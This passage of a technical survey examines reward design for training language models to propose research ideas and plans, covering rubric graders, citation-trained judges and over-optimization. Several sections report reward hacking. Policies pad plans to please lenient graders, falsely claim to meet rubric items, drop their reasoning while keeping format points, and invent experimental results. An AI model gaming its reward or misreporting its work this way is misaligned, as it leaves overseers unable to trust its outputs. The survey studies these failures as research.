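The researchers ran the test five times without a false match, but each run used the same 177 sets, so the results show that the panel is consistent but not that it would be right about new ideas. They also used these sets to choose the design, which tends to inflate the chosen design's score. Panels with two, four or six analysts all reached 1.00, while one with three analysts reached 0.962, a difference of about one verdict.

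Precision also depends on how common real matches are. They made up nearly a third of the test sets, but an untrained policy may produce them far less often. The panel accepted none of about 121 non-matches, which rules out a false acceptance rate above about 2.4%. If the true rate were 2.4% and only 2 in 100 of the policy's ideas were real matches, the panel would correctly reward 0.6 of every 100 ideas and wrongly reward about 2.4, so four fifths of the rewards would be false. The real figure may be much lower, but 177 examples are too few to establish that. Fifteen passes through the full training set, with eight ideas per question, would require nearly 300,000 verdicts.

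### Good ideas that the authors didn't have

A reward for agreement favors rediscovery. If the policy answers the greenhouse question with the night curtain, it gets little or no reward, even if curtains save more fuel than warm soil does. Under GRPO, if another output in the group matches the paper, the curtain answer gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. He-Yueya and colleagues accept that the real insight is only one of many that could follow from the parent papers, but they instruct their judge to lower the score of any statement that proposes a new framework or direction.

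*Debate as Reward* replies that language models judge similarity more reliably than novelty. This is plausible, because judging similarity only requires comparing two given texts, while judging novelty requires knowing what other researchers have done. A reward that misses good ideas may also do less damage than one that accepts bad ones, since the policy will learn to produce the bad ideas that are rewarded.

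Similarity can also be hard to judge. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged whether generated ideas matched later papers. Their agreement was little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Questions with no hidden paper provide better evidence. For *Debate as Reward*, PhD students supplied 30 open questions from their own research, and experts rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. The trained model scored higher than the original model for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). Training on agreement therefore doesn't seem to have made the model's ideas more conventional, although some of the gain in novelty probably comes from how the ideas were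 selected. The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, whereas the original model appears to have written only one.

Accepting a match with any later paper would penalize fewer good ideas. Li and colleagues do this in a benchmark, not a reward. A model reads a field's recent papers and proposes five ideas, and a judge compares each idea with the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. Under this rule, the night curtain would count if any other team had published it.

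This creates a different problem, because a vague idea matches more papers. At least one paper matched in 76% of cases for GPT-4.1 and in 95% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A judge that saw none of the later papers rated Qwen's ideas as broader. Across the models in that comparison, the match rate rose from 0.205 for the most specific group of ideas to 0.406 for the broadest. Li and colleagues can't say how much of Qwen's lead this explains. Still, a policy trained on such a reward could probably double its score just by being less specific, so the reward would need a separate term for detail.

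*IdeaScientist* (2026) instead combines two scores, one for agreement with a reference paper and one that needs no reference. The second score can in principle reward a good idea that isn't in the reference paper. But it was high from the start, while agreement had more room to improve, so much of the optimization pressure on the policy may still have come from the reference.

### When the policy has already read the paper

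Hiding a paper's contribution doesn't work if the paper was in the model's pretraining data. This *contamination* inflates benchmark scores. During training, the reward also reinforces recalling the paper, which doesn't help the model answer open questions.

One example from Gu and colleagues may show this. Given the problem of how to improve language models' reasoning by having them plan first, their model, MoRI, proposed a method called LEPA, short for "Learning via Episodic Plan Abstraction". *Learning to Plan Before Answering* (Zhang, Sung and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a method called LEPA, in which a model writes an abstract plan, uses it to solve a problem, and trains on the plans that led to correct solutions. MoRI's method does much the same.

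The shared idea proves little on its own, since two other systems given the same problem also proposed planning before solving. But they called their methods HLPCE and HiPAR. The MoRI model's matching acronym is hard to explain unless the model had seen the real paper or the name had leaked into its prompt. The paper could have been in the base model's pretraining data or among the imitation training examples, which include whole method sections.

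Developers usually try to prevent contamination by testing models on papers published after a cutoff date. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a benchmark of claims in materials science, points out that this works only if the model's training data includes nothing from after that date. He-Yueya and colleagues trained on papers from before July 2023 and tested on later ones, but their cutoff applies only to their own training examples. Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, and its earlier training data may have included many of the test papers. Memory alone can't explain the improvement, because any memory of those papers was already there when the model scored 4.75, before the researchers trained it. However, their training could have taught the model to make better use of that memory.

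*Debate as Reward* removes papers that appeared before the base model's knowledge cutoff and uses a test judge with the same cutoff. But it gives that cutoff as September 2024, and ICLR 2024 took place that May, so the conference's papers were already public.

A stated cutoff may not be enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts.

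*Test of Time* (2025) describes two common checks for contamination: rewriting the questions to see whether performance drops, and comparing performance on questions from before and after the model's cutoff. Rewriting is less useful for research ideas, since a model that has memorized an idea may still produce it when the problem is reworded. The GIANTS papers run to January 2026, so He-Yueya and colleagues could compare the gain on papers from before and after Qwen3's release. If the gain were just as large on the later papers, memorization could not be its main cause.

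The cleanest test is to record a model's ideas before the papers used to judge them exist, as Li and colleagues recommend. For training, the nearest equivalent is to compute rewards only from papers published after the base model's training cutoff. This sharply limits the number of usable papers, because a model with a cutoff six months ago leaves only six months of literature, and a newer base model leaves even less.

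## Grading research plans with rubrics

A reward for matching a paper gives a low score to a good plan that takes a different approach. A rubric can be more flexible because it lists what a good plan must do. Goel and colleagues developed a way to extract rubrics from papers automatically and use them to train a model to write research plans. Their paper appeared in December 2025 and later at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Several newer methods build on it.

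### From a paper to ten requirements

Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it writes a research goal, 15 requirements for a good plan, and a reference solution. The goal describes the situation before anyone had the insight. Claude-4-Sonnet then cuts the 15 requirements to ten, scores each resulting set for quality, and keeps the best one. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper. Goel and colleagues built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative fields.

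One research goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat constraints stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others check for things the goal doesn't mention, such as exploring a wide range of uses for each tool. One item calls for trial and error that simulates how people learn to use tools. That sounds more like the original paper's method than a general requirement, so the rubric still partly rewards rediscovering that method. Experts who reviewed the machine-learning rubrics rated 84% of the items as necessary for a good plan.

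### How the grader scores a plan

The policy sees only the goal, while the grader also sees the rubric and the reference solution. For each rubric item, the grader looks at the relevant part of the plan and lists any of seven general guidelines that it violates:

1. It meets all the criteria in the item.
2. It gives specific details of how to do the work.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
4. It has a well-justified rationale.
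5. It takes no more cost or effort than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical issues.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

An item passes only if the grader finds no violations. For a plan to find out why the grower's east-bench seedlings are taller, the grading might look like this (an invented example):

| Rubric item | What the plan proposes | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the effect of heat from that of light | "We will control for light" | Not specific | Fail |
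| Assign trays at random | Draw lots to put sixty trays on heated or unheated mats | None | Pass |
| Measure height without bias | Have three outside laboratories measure every seedling daily | Unnecessary cost | Fail |

This test is strict, since a passage with an independent 90% chance of meeting each guideline would pass only 48% of the time.

The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{items passed}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - P$$

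where $P$ is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the tags that mark its start and end, and 0 otherwise. A plan that passes 7 of 10 items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Even a plan that passes every item earns 0 if it breaks the limit, the same as a short plan that passes none.

Goel and colleagues added the 750-word cap because plans grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan has more chances to address each rubric item, and LLM judges tend to favor length. The cap doesn't apply to the reasoning before the plan, and it can't stop the policy from cramming more steps into the plan itself.

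### Why a model can grade plans it could not write

The grader is a frozen copy of Qwen-3-30B, the model that the main training run starts from. The policy can still learn from its grades because the rubric makes grading easier than writing. To write a good plan for the seedlings, a model has to realize that the morning sun might also explain the difference, but the grader only has to read the item about light and check whether the plan deals with it. The knowledge in the rubric comes from the researchers who wrote the paper. Freezing the grader keeps its standards from drifting as the policy changes.

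The copy's grades were too lenient at first. Goel and colleagues made them stricter by prompting the copy to list a plan's weaknesses before applying the rubric, which also brought its grades closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's.

The rubric gives the grader more of an advantage over the policy on some guidelines than on others. It lists what a plan should contain but rarely settles whether a step is worth the resources it requires. There the grader relies mostly on its own judgment, which is no better than the policy's was before training.

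### What the experts preferred

In the 225-hour human study, 25 machine-learning experts compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 test goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison. After catching one annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, so that answers from a chatbot given the guidelines would probably contain a telltale phrase.

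The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. On the goals where all three experts agreed, it won 31 to 2. But the average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the trained model lost on two of the five specific criteria.

| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
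| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Experts noted that the original model's plans were simpler but were often vague or violated stated constraints. Training made the plans more thorough and also more complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the figure for outcomes is a prediction. In the ICML version, Goel and colleagues add that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

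For medical papers and preprints, the evidence comes only from LLM judges. Across the three collections, training led to a 12–22% relative increase in the share of rubric items passed. When the judges compared whole plans directly, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro usually preferred the trained models' plans, but Claude-4-Sonnet preferred them in only 29% of comparisons in both the medical and preprint collections.

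A model trained only on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it learned something that isn't specific to medicine. It may have learned to plan better in general, or to write in a style that graders like in any field.

### What each part of the recipe added

Goel and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen-3-4B, in several ways to find out which parts of the method mattered. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the results on goals not used in training.

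| Version | Rubric items passed |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0% |
| Supervised imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B grader, KL penalty | 21.7% |
| Same, but the grader does not see the reference solution | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30B grader, KL penalty | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30B grader, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
| Same, without the paper-specific rubric | 20.9% |
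| Same, without the seven guidelines | 19.8% |

The result for imitation is surprising because the reference solutions themselves passed 24.1% of items. The model learned their style, including the opening word, but began to miss even requirements stated in the goal. Its error in predicting the text of unseen reference solutions fell from 1.98 to 1.13, so this error was a poor indicator of plan quality.

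Removing the KL penalty raised the score by 6.4 points, even though the penalty's coefficient had been only 0.001. Because a language model assigned the reward, removing the penalty might have risked reward hacking, but Goel and colleagues read some of the plans and found no obvious sign of it. The plans they read had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. These runs lasted only 200 steps, though, and the penalty might be more useful in a longer run.

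The paper-specific rubric probably explains part of the loss in feasibility. In a separate comparison, LLM judges preferred plans from the model trained with the full reward to plans from the model trained with the general guidelines alone, by 63% to 37%. On feasibility, they preferred the full-reward plans only 16% of the time. Each rubric item requires the plan to include something, and only the guideline on cost and effort discourages additions.

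### Over-optimization after step 120

During the main training run, Claude-4-Sonnet was a held-out grader that scored plans but never supplied the reward. Its scores rose along with the training grader's until about step 120. After that, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. This is over-optimization, which researchers had already measured with learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with rubric rewards, where true quality on tasks unlike those in training rises and then declines.

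Because the grader lists the guidelines that each passage violates, Goel and colleagues could see where the two sets of scores diverged. The clearest failure was on cost and effort, where the training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient while Claude rated them as less and less efficient. Both graders' specificity scores improved until about step 140, after which only the training grader's continued to improve. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training grader's scores.

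For each model, they kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that Claude scored highest on validation goals, which was step 100 for the machine-learning and preprint models and step 140 for the medical one. Claude's overall preferences matched those of the expert majority only half the time, but the experts' low feasibility ratings support its assessment of cost. Those ratings also show that stopping at the best overall score can't fix a guideline on which plans get worse throughout training. The experts judged plans from step 100, before the overall scores diverged, and the plans were already too complicated.

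### Easy items and lenient graders

A rubric item gives the grader less of an advantage if the policy can work it out from the goal. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check for this and found that 31.3% of the items in the machine-learning collection could be inferred from the goal alone. A policy might satisfy some of these by paraphrasing the goal, although the guideline on specific detail should catch the most superficial attempts. *PaperGym* draws the question from a paper's goal and background and the reference answer from its method and experiments, which reduces the share of inferable items to 3.7%.

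It isn't clear how much that improves training. In one of their tests, rubrics written from the question alone trained a small model slightly better than rubrics written with the answer in view (13.2 against 12.3 on a benchmark of proposed methods). Combining the two kinds of rubric worked best, at 14.2. A rubric item that repeats a stated constraint can still be useful, because a plan that ignores the constraint is bad.

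Lenient grading is a more serious problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models on medical and science questions. Judged against the panel's majority, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is the same family and size as the grader used for research plans, wrongly gave credit in 31% of its science judgments and 37% of its medical ones. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5%. Making the grader list weaknesses first may well reduce such errors, but this comparison didn't test that.

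Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and tracked the items for which a policy had just begun to earn credit. In science, the share of these items that the whole panel rejected rose from 63% to 75% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 19% and 28%. Both graders mistakenly passed items when they found only part of what was required, inferred content that the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. If a rubric item asked the grower to randomize the trays and hide the treatment from the person measuring them, such a grader might pass a plan that only randomized the trays.

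A stronger grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Even in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. However, the experts who compared research plans preferred the trained model before they saw the rubric. The general guidelines and the length cap may have helped, since they cover some of what a list of required content misses.

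A policy can also learn to say that its answer satisfies the rubric when it does not. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models increasingly made this claim even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The paper's stricter grading prompt requires the judge to quote supporting text for each rubric item about content. *Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random subset of items at each training step, so the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training begins.

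### Getting more out of each grade

A grader that checks ten items against seven guidelines produces a lot of information, but the policy receives only a single number, such as 0.7. Wang and colleagues therefore use the rubric twice. First, they give it to a copy of the model that acts as a teacher, and train the policy, which doesn't see the rubric, to match the teacher's token probabilities. Then they use the rubric to compute the reward for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks was 33.7 before training, 35.9 after GRPO alone and 38.6 after both stages.

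Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026), in *CoGTRL*, have the policy write a short passage of reasoning before each step of a research method. OpenAI's o3-mini scores every passage and every step, and the reward combines the results:

$$R = R_{\text{step}} + \gamma R_{\text{uplift}} + \lambda R_{\text{struct}}, \qquad R_{\text{uplift}} = R_{\text{step}}\,\sigma(R_{\text{trace}} - 0.6)$$

Here $R_{\text{step}}$ and $R_{\text{trace}}$ score the quality of the steps and the reasoning from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{struct}}$ rewards the required format. The weights are $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the steps score 0.8, the uplift term is 0.48 with perfect reasoning and 0.28 with the worst possible reasoning. Good reasoning therefore earns more when it comes with good steps. But the formula doesn't measure whether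 the reasoning improved the steps. Although the grader scores each step, GRPO gives every token in the output the same advantage.

On AI problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.0 without training, 48.5 after GRPO on the steps alone and 52.6 with the full method. Replacing the uplift term with a separate reward for reasoning lowered the score to 50.7. The fully trained model scored 49.5 when it had to skip the reasoning, so the reasoning seemed to help. Four graduate students ranked methods written by the untrained model, the GRPO model and the fully trained model, and those from the fully trained model won 71.4% of their pairwise comparisons.

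*EvoIdeator* (2026) gives the policy written feedback. Its judge checks each research idea against nine general items. For every failed item, it quotes the faulty passage, explains the problem and suggests an edit. The policy then revises the idea, and the rewards for the draft and the revision are added together.

Five items are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, the problem, risks and the method. The other four cover layout, writing, innovation and length. If an idea passes $p$ primary and $s$ secondary items, the reward is

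$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4 \\ p + s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The published formula is meant to put scientific rigor first, but it can penalize it. An idea that passes three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. If the policy fixes one more primary item, the reward falls to 4, and an idea that passes all nine items earns only 5. Giving 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item would preserve the intended order. The fault may have had little effect on first drafts, which passed only about 1.5 primary items on average after training. Revised ideas passed about 3.2, which is close to where the reward drops.

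Revision with feedback improved the trained and untrained models by about the same amount. Training therefore produced better first drafts, but there is little sign that it helped the model use criticism. Even after revision, only 31% of the trained model's ideas passed the feasibility check, compared with 25% for the untrained model and 54% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also the judge in this test. No human experts rated the ideas.

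Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, reward improvement from one draft of a research idea to the next. A reward model sees the previous draft, the new draft and the idea from a real paper, scores both drafts and returns the difference. The total over $K$ revisions is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[s(y_k) - s(y_{k-1})\right]$$

where $s(y_k)$ is the score of draft $k$. If the reward model always gives the same draft the same score, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the last score minus the first. Drafts that score 7, 8 and 8 then earn 1, while drafts that score 2, 5 and 7 earn 5. A policy could therefore raise its reward by starting with a worse draft. Adding the final draft's own score to the reward would make this less profitable.

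To resist reward hacking, Fan and colleagues split the judge's work between two models. One comments on each draft and suggests improvements. The other decides whether the new draft is better and supplies the reward. The policy therefore can't earn reward just by tailoring drafts to the first model's feedback. It can still exploit the reward model's preferences, so ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000 incur a penalty. The main experiments don't include a version in which one model does both jobs, so they don't show how much the split helps.

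The final ideas improved with training. A panel of five language models preferred them to those of the untrained 14-billion-parameter model in 81% of comparisons on novelty and 88% on feasibility. Experts in law, education and biotechnology, three fields absent from the training data, also compared the trained model's ideas with GPT-4o's. The trained model won slightly more often than not on novelty in all three fields, but it lost on feasibility in all three, including all ten education comparisons in which the experts picked a winner. It beat its untrained version on feasibility in each field, so the gap with GPT-4o probably comes more from the limits of a small model than from any harm done by the reward.

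## Learning a reward from citations, peer review and researchers' preferences

A rubric has to state what a good plan contains, but scientists also judge research without stating their criteria, by choosing which papers to cite and which conference submissions to accept. A reward model can learn to predict those choices and then score unpublished ideas. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *reinforcement learning from community feedback* in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They train a judge model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then use it to reward a second model for the research ideas it proposes.

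### Training a judge on citations

A paper's citation count depends on its field and age as well as its quality. Tong and colleagues therefore pair papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time. They keep a pair only if the counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 don't, because the difference is only 25% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints, and 83% of the pairs are in physics.

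The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. Its reward is 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, so the judge's own training is a form of RLVR with citation counts as the answer key.

The main test used 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps (at least 32 citations and 50%). A pair counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

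| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | – |

The smallest model started far below chance, probably because it tended to choose by position. Much of its improvement may come from learning to give the same answer whichever order a pair is shown in. At the top of the table, the trained 30B judge beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs in 1,000, which is within sampling error. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. Training produced a small judge about as good as a frontier model, which is useful when a training run needs many judgments.

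Some of this accuracy could come from hindsight. In one example, the judge supports its choice of a 2018 software library by stating that the library has over 10,000 citations. But the 30B model's accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that appeared after the base models' release, and memory can't explain that increase.

A judge might also learn which researchers and topics are popular. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer scientist as an author and came from the same quarter and subfield, and another 245 pairs closely matched by topic. Training still improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so famous names and broad topics don't account for the whole gain. But an abstract can reveal prestige. In one test pair, the judge correctly picked Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on a tool for extracting information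 from documents, citing "brand power" in its reasoning.

### Tournament rewards

The second model, Scientific Thinker, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It produces eight ideas per prompt. The judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and the reward is the share that an idea wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of idea } i}{G-1}$$

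where $G$ is the number of ideas in the group. With four ideas, a clear ranking gives:

| Idea | Wins | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

GRPO always compares outputs within a group, but here the raw reward is relative too, so the best of four bad ideas still earns 1. Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, and the reward curve stays flat whether the policy gets better or worse. Developers could track progress by adding a fixed opponent, such as a real paper's abstract. To stop GRPO from reinforcing the best of four bad ideas, they would also have to skip any group in which every idea lost to that opponent.

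The tournament also discards the size of the differences. If idea A were brilliant and the other three nearly equal in quality, the rewards could still be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The advantage is that the judge never has to give an idea a numerical score, and comparing each idea with several others averages out its random mistakes, though not a consistent preference, such as one for catchy names. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best of eight ideas wins 5.6 of its 7 comparisons on average.

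These comparisons are probably harder than the judge's training pairs, which excluded close calls. Eight follow-ups to one paper, all from the same model, are likely to be similar in quality.

### How much of the gain comes from citations

Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on whether the trained or the original model had the better idea, using 200 seed papers from the training period and 200 later ones. They also trained a version with an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the judge, without the citation training. The 30B policy's win rates over its untrained self were:

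| Judge supplying the reward | January–July papers | August–December papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A policy that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time. On the earlier papers, training against the citation-trained judge raised the win rate 31.5 points above that level, and training against the ordinary judge raised it 23 points. The citation data therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points, or about 27%. On the later papers, the share is 38%. On the log-odds scale that underlies Elo ratings, the shares are 33% and 45%. These estimates are rough, since 8.5 points is only 17 of 200 seed papers. But on both scales, most of the gain came from training against judgments that an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model could already make without the citation data.

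The three evaluators were also asked the same question as the judge that supplied the reward, namely which of two papers has the higher citation count. Their majority vote is right for 84.4% of the benchmark's real pairs, but that accuracy may not carry over to generated ideas, because their abstracts describe studies that nobody has done. In the abstract for one idea, called UG-VR, the trained model claims better results in mathematics, programming and science. The untrained model invents results too, perhaps because the prompt asks for something like a typical paper's abstract. A reported result in a real abstract is some evidence that the idea works, but here the policy can simply make up a better result, as with the invented root temperatures in the greenhouse.

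One of Gemini's reasons for preferring UG-VR was that it was "better-branded". The win rate shows that the policy learned to write abstracts that language models predict researchers will cite. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

### Ideas without names or results

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, remove much of what a judge could use as a shortcut. A language model condenses each paper into a card with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan. The model leaves out the results and replaces coined names with plain descriptions. The benchmark contains 3,056 comparisons of these cards, with labels from peer review, citations or experts who compared the ideas directly.

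Tong's judge scored 60.6% on Xin and colleagues' citation pairs and 51.6% on their review pairs. Random guessing scores 50% on both. In the judge's own paper, the 30B version had scored 88.5% on pairs with different review scores, but those pairs compared the top tenth of conference submissions with the bottom tenth. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, while Xin and colleagues accept a gap of 0.5. Tong's judge agreed with experts only 20% of the time on pairs where they had compared a human's idea with a language model's.

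The unfamiliar format may explain part of this, because the judge trained on abstracts. But GPT-5.5, which had no such training, reached only 58.8% on the citation pairs when it reviewed the cards. Much of what makes citations predictable seems to lie in the topic, the names and the reported results. A new idea has no results yet, and a policy can give it any name.

Xin and colleagues trained their own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs. About 44% came from conference reviews and 28% from citations, and automated methods supplied the rest, for example by deliberately weakening an idea's novelty or feasibility. The model gives each idea a score $r$, and training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss:

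$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(I^+) - r(I^-)\big)$$

Here $I^+$ is the preferred idea, $I^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a one-point lead for the preferred idea reduces it to 0.31. Scoring eight ideas takes eight calls to the model instead of 28 comparisons. However, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero and a high score doesn't mean that an idea is good enough to pursue.

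The better version of IdeaReward got 72.4% of citation pairs and 67.8% of review pairs right, more than any of the 23 other evaluators. Two people ranked the cards for 50 pairs, settled their disagreements by discussion, and matched the citation label in 84% of them. Unless they recognized some of the papers, the cards contain information the model has not learned to use.

IdeaReward has so far been used to select ideas, but not to train a model to write them. When it picked the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics, experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of non-tied comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning would exploit its errors more than choosing among seven ideas does. One possible weakness is that 826 of its training pairs were labeled on the assumption that a human's idea is better than a language model's, so a policy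 might score well by imitating how researchers write.

### One reward model per researcher

Citations and reviews combine the opinions of many people. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead built a separate reward model for each researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models rated the same 2,000 ideas, a small set compared with the 25,139 sets of expert ratings used for another reward model. A 27-billion-parameter model learned each rater's preferences and then provided the rewards for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

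The reward models predicted the two people's preferences between held-out ideas as follows:

| Reward model learned from | Accuracy for PhD researcher 1 | Accuracy for PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

For each researcher, their own model was the most accurate, but the other researcher's model came close. The three models that learned from language models did much worse, even though they received a literature review that the human-trained models did not. These results are stronger evidence that language models are poor substitutes for these two researchers than that each researcher needs a personal reward model.

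The policy's reward combines taste with several penalties:

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - p_{\text{quality}} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

Before the reward model scores an idea for taste, another model rewrites it in neutral language to reduce the effect of promotional wording. A quality judge then rates the original idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each point below 4 subtracts 0.25 from the reward. The judge lowers the faithfulness rating if the idea presents an expected outcome as an established result, a rule that might have caught the invented results in UG-VR. Ideas of up to 2,000 characters receive no length penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 2 at 4,000 characters. Suppose an idea in the correct format scores 4.6 for taste, gets quality ratings of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and is 2,500 characters long. Its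 reward is 4.6 − 1.25 − 0.5, or 2.85.

The quality judge mattered more than the taste model. When Terra rated ideas from its own policy, it rated the full version higher than one trained without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, and higher than one trained without the taste model in 51 of 76. A learned model of someone's taste therefore seems easy to exploit when little else constrains the policy.

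One PhD researcher preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Coin flips would give 19 or more about one time in ten. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own policy with ideas from the other's, so the human results don't test personalization directly. The language models made that comparison and chose their own policy's ideas 63% to 97% of the time.

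### Follow-up choices and measured success

Authors also express a preference when they recommend future work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight language models a project's goal and results and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders and chose the authors' direction both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose it 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

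Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and it would make a weak reward. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction resembled the project description more closely than the alternative did, so a policy trained on this reward could reach 80% agreement by learning to pick the more similar text. None of the eight models agreed with the authors that often.

The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about panels of language models, such as the one that evaluated Scientific Thinker. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative in both orders. If models share preferences, their majority vote is weaker evidence than the same vote from independent experts.

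*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses benchmark results instead of opinions. It collects 11,488 pairs of methods from leaderboards, removes names and results from the descriptions, and labels the method that scored higher. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to give only the answer picked the higher-scoring method in both presentation orders for 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. This advantage did not carry over to recent benchmarks outside the model's own field of language processing, where the model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

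Reward hacking arose in this project when the researchers wanted the model to explain its predictions. The reward was +3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for using the right format. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still received the format points. When the researchers penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, the model began repeating three or four sentences before its answer. The remedy already described, starting from examples of complete reasoning, helped in one run, but the explanations still shrank under another variant of GRPO. In some explanations, the model favored an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

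None of this clearly hurt the predictions. The model trained without examples scored 72.7%, and the one with coherent reasoning scored 71.4%. A developer who needs only a score could accept empty explanations, but they would mislead a scientist who relied on them to understand why one method should win. The paper proposes using forecasters like this as reward models but does not train an idea generator with one.

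### Expertise or fashion

The case for community verdicts is that they combine more expertise than any single reviewer has. A citation usually means that another researcher found the work relevant, so a high citation count reflects many such judgments. Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume's view that the shared judgment of competent critics can set a standard of taste. Their best evidence is that training on citations also made the judge more accurate on verdicts it wasn't mainly trained on. The 30B judge's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% on conference review scores, and from 65.0% to 70.6% on citations in biology. Its main training set included no biology except some quantitative biology.

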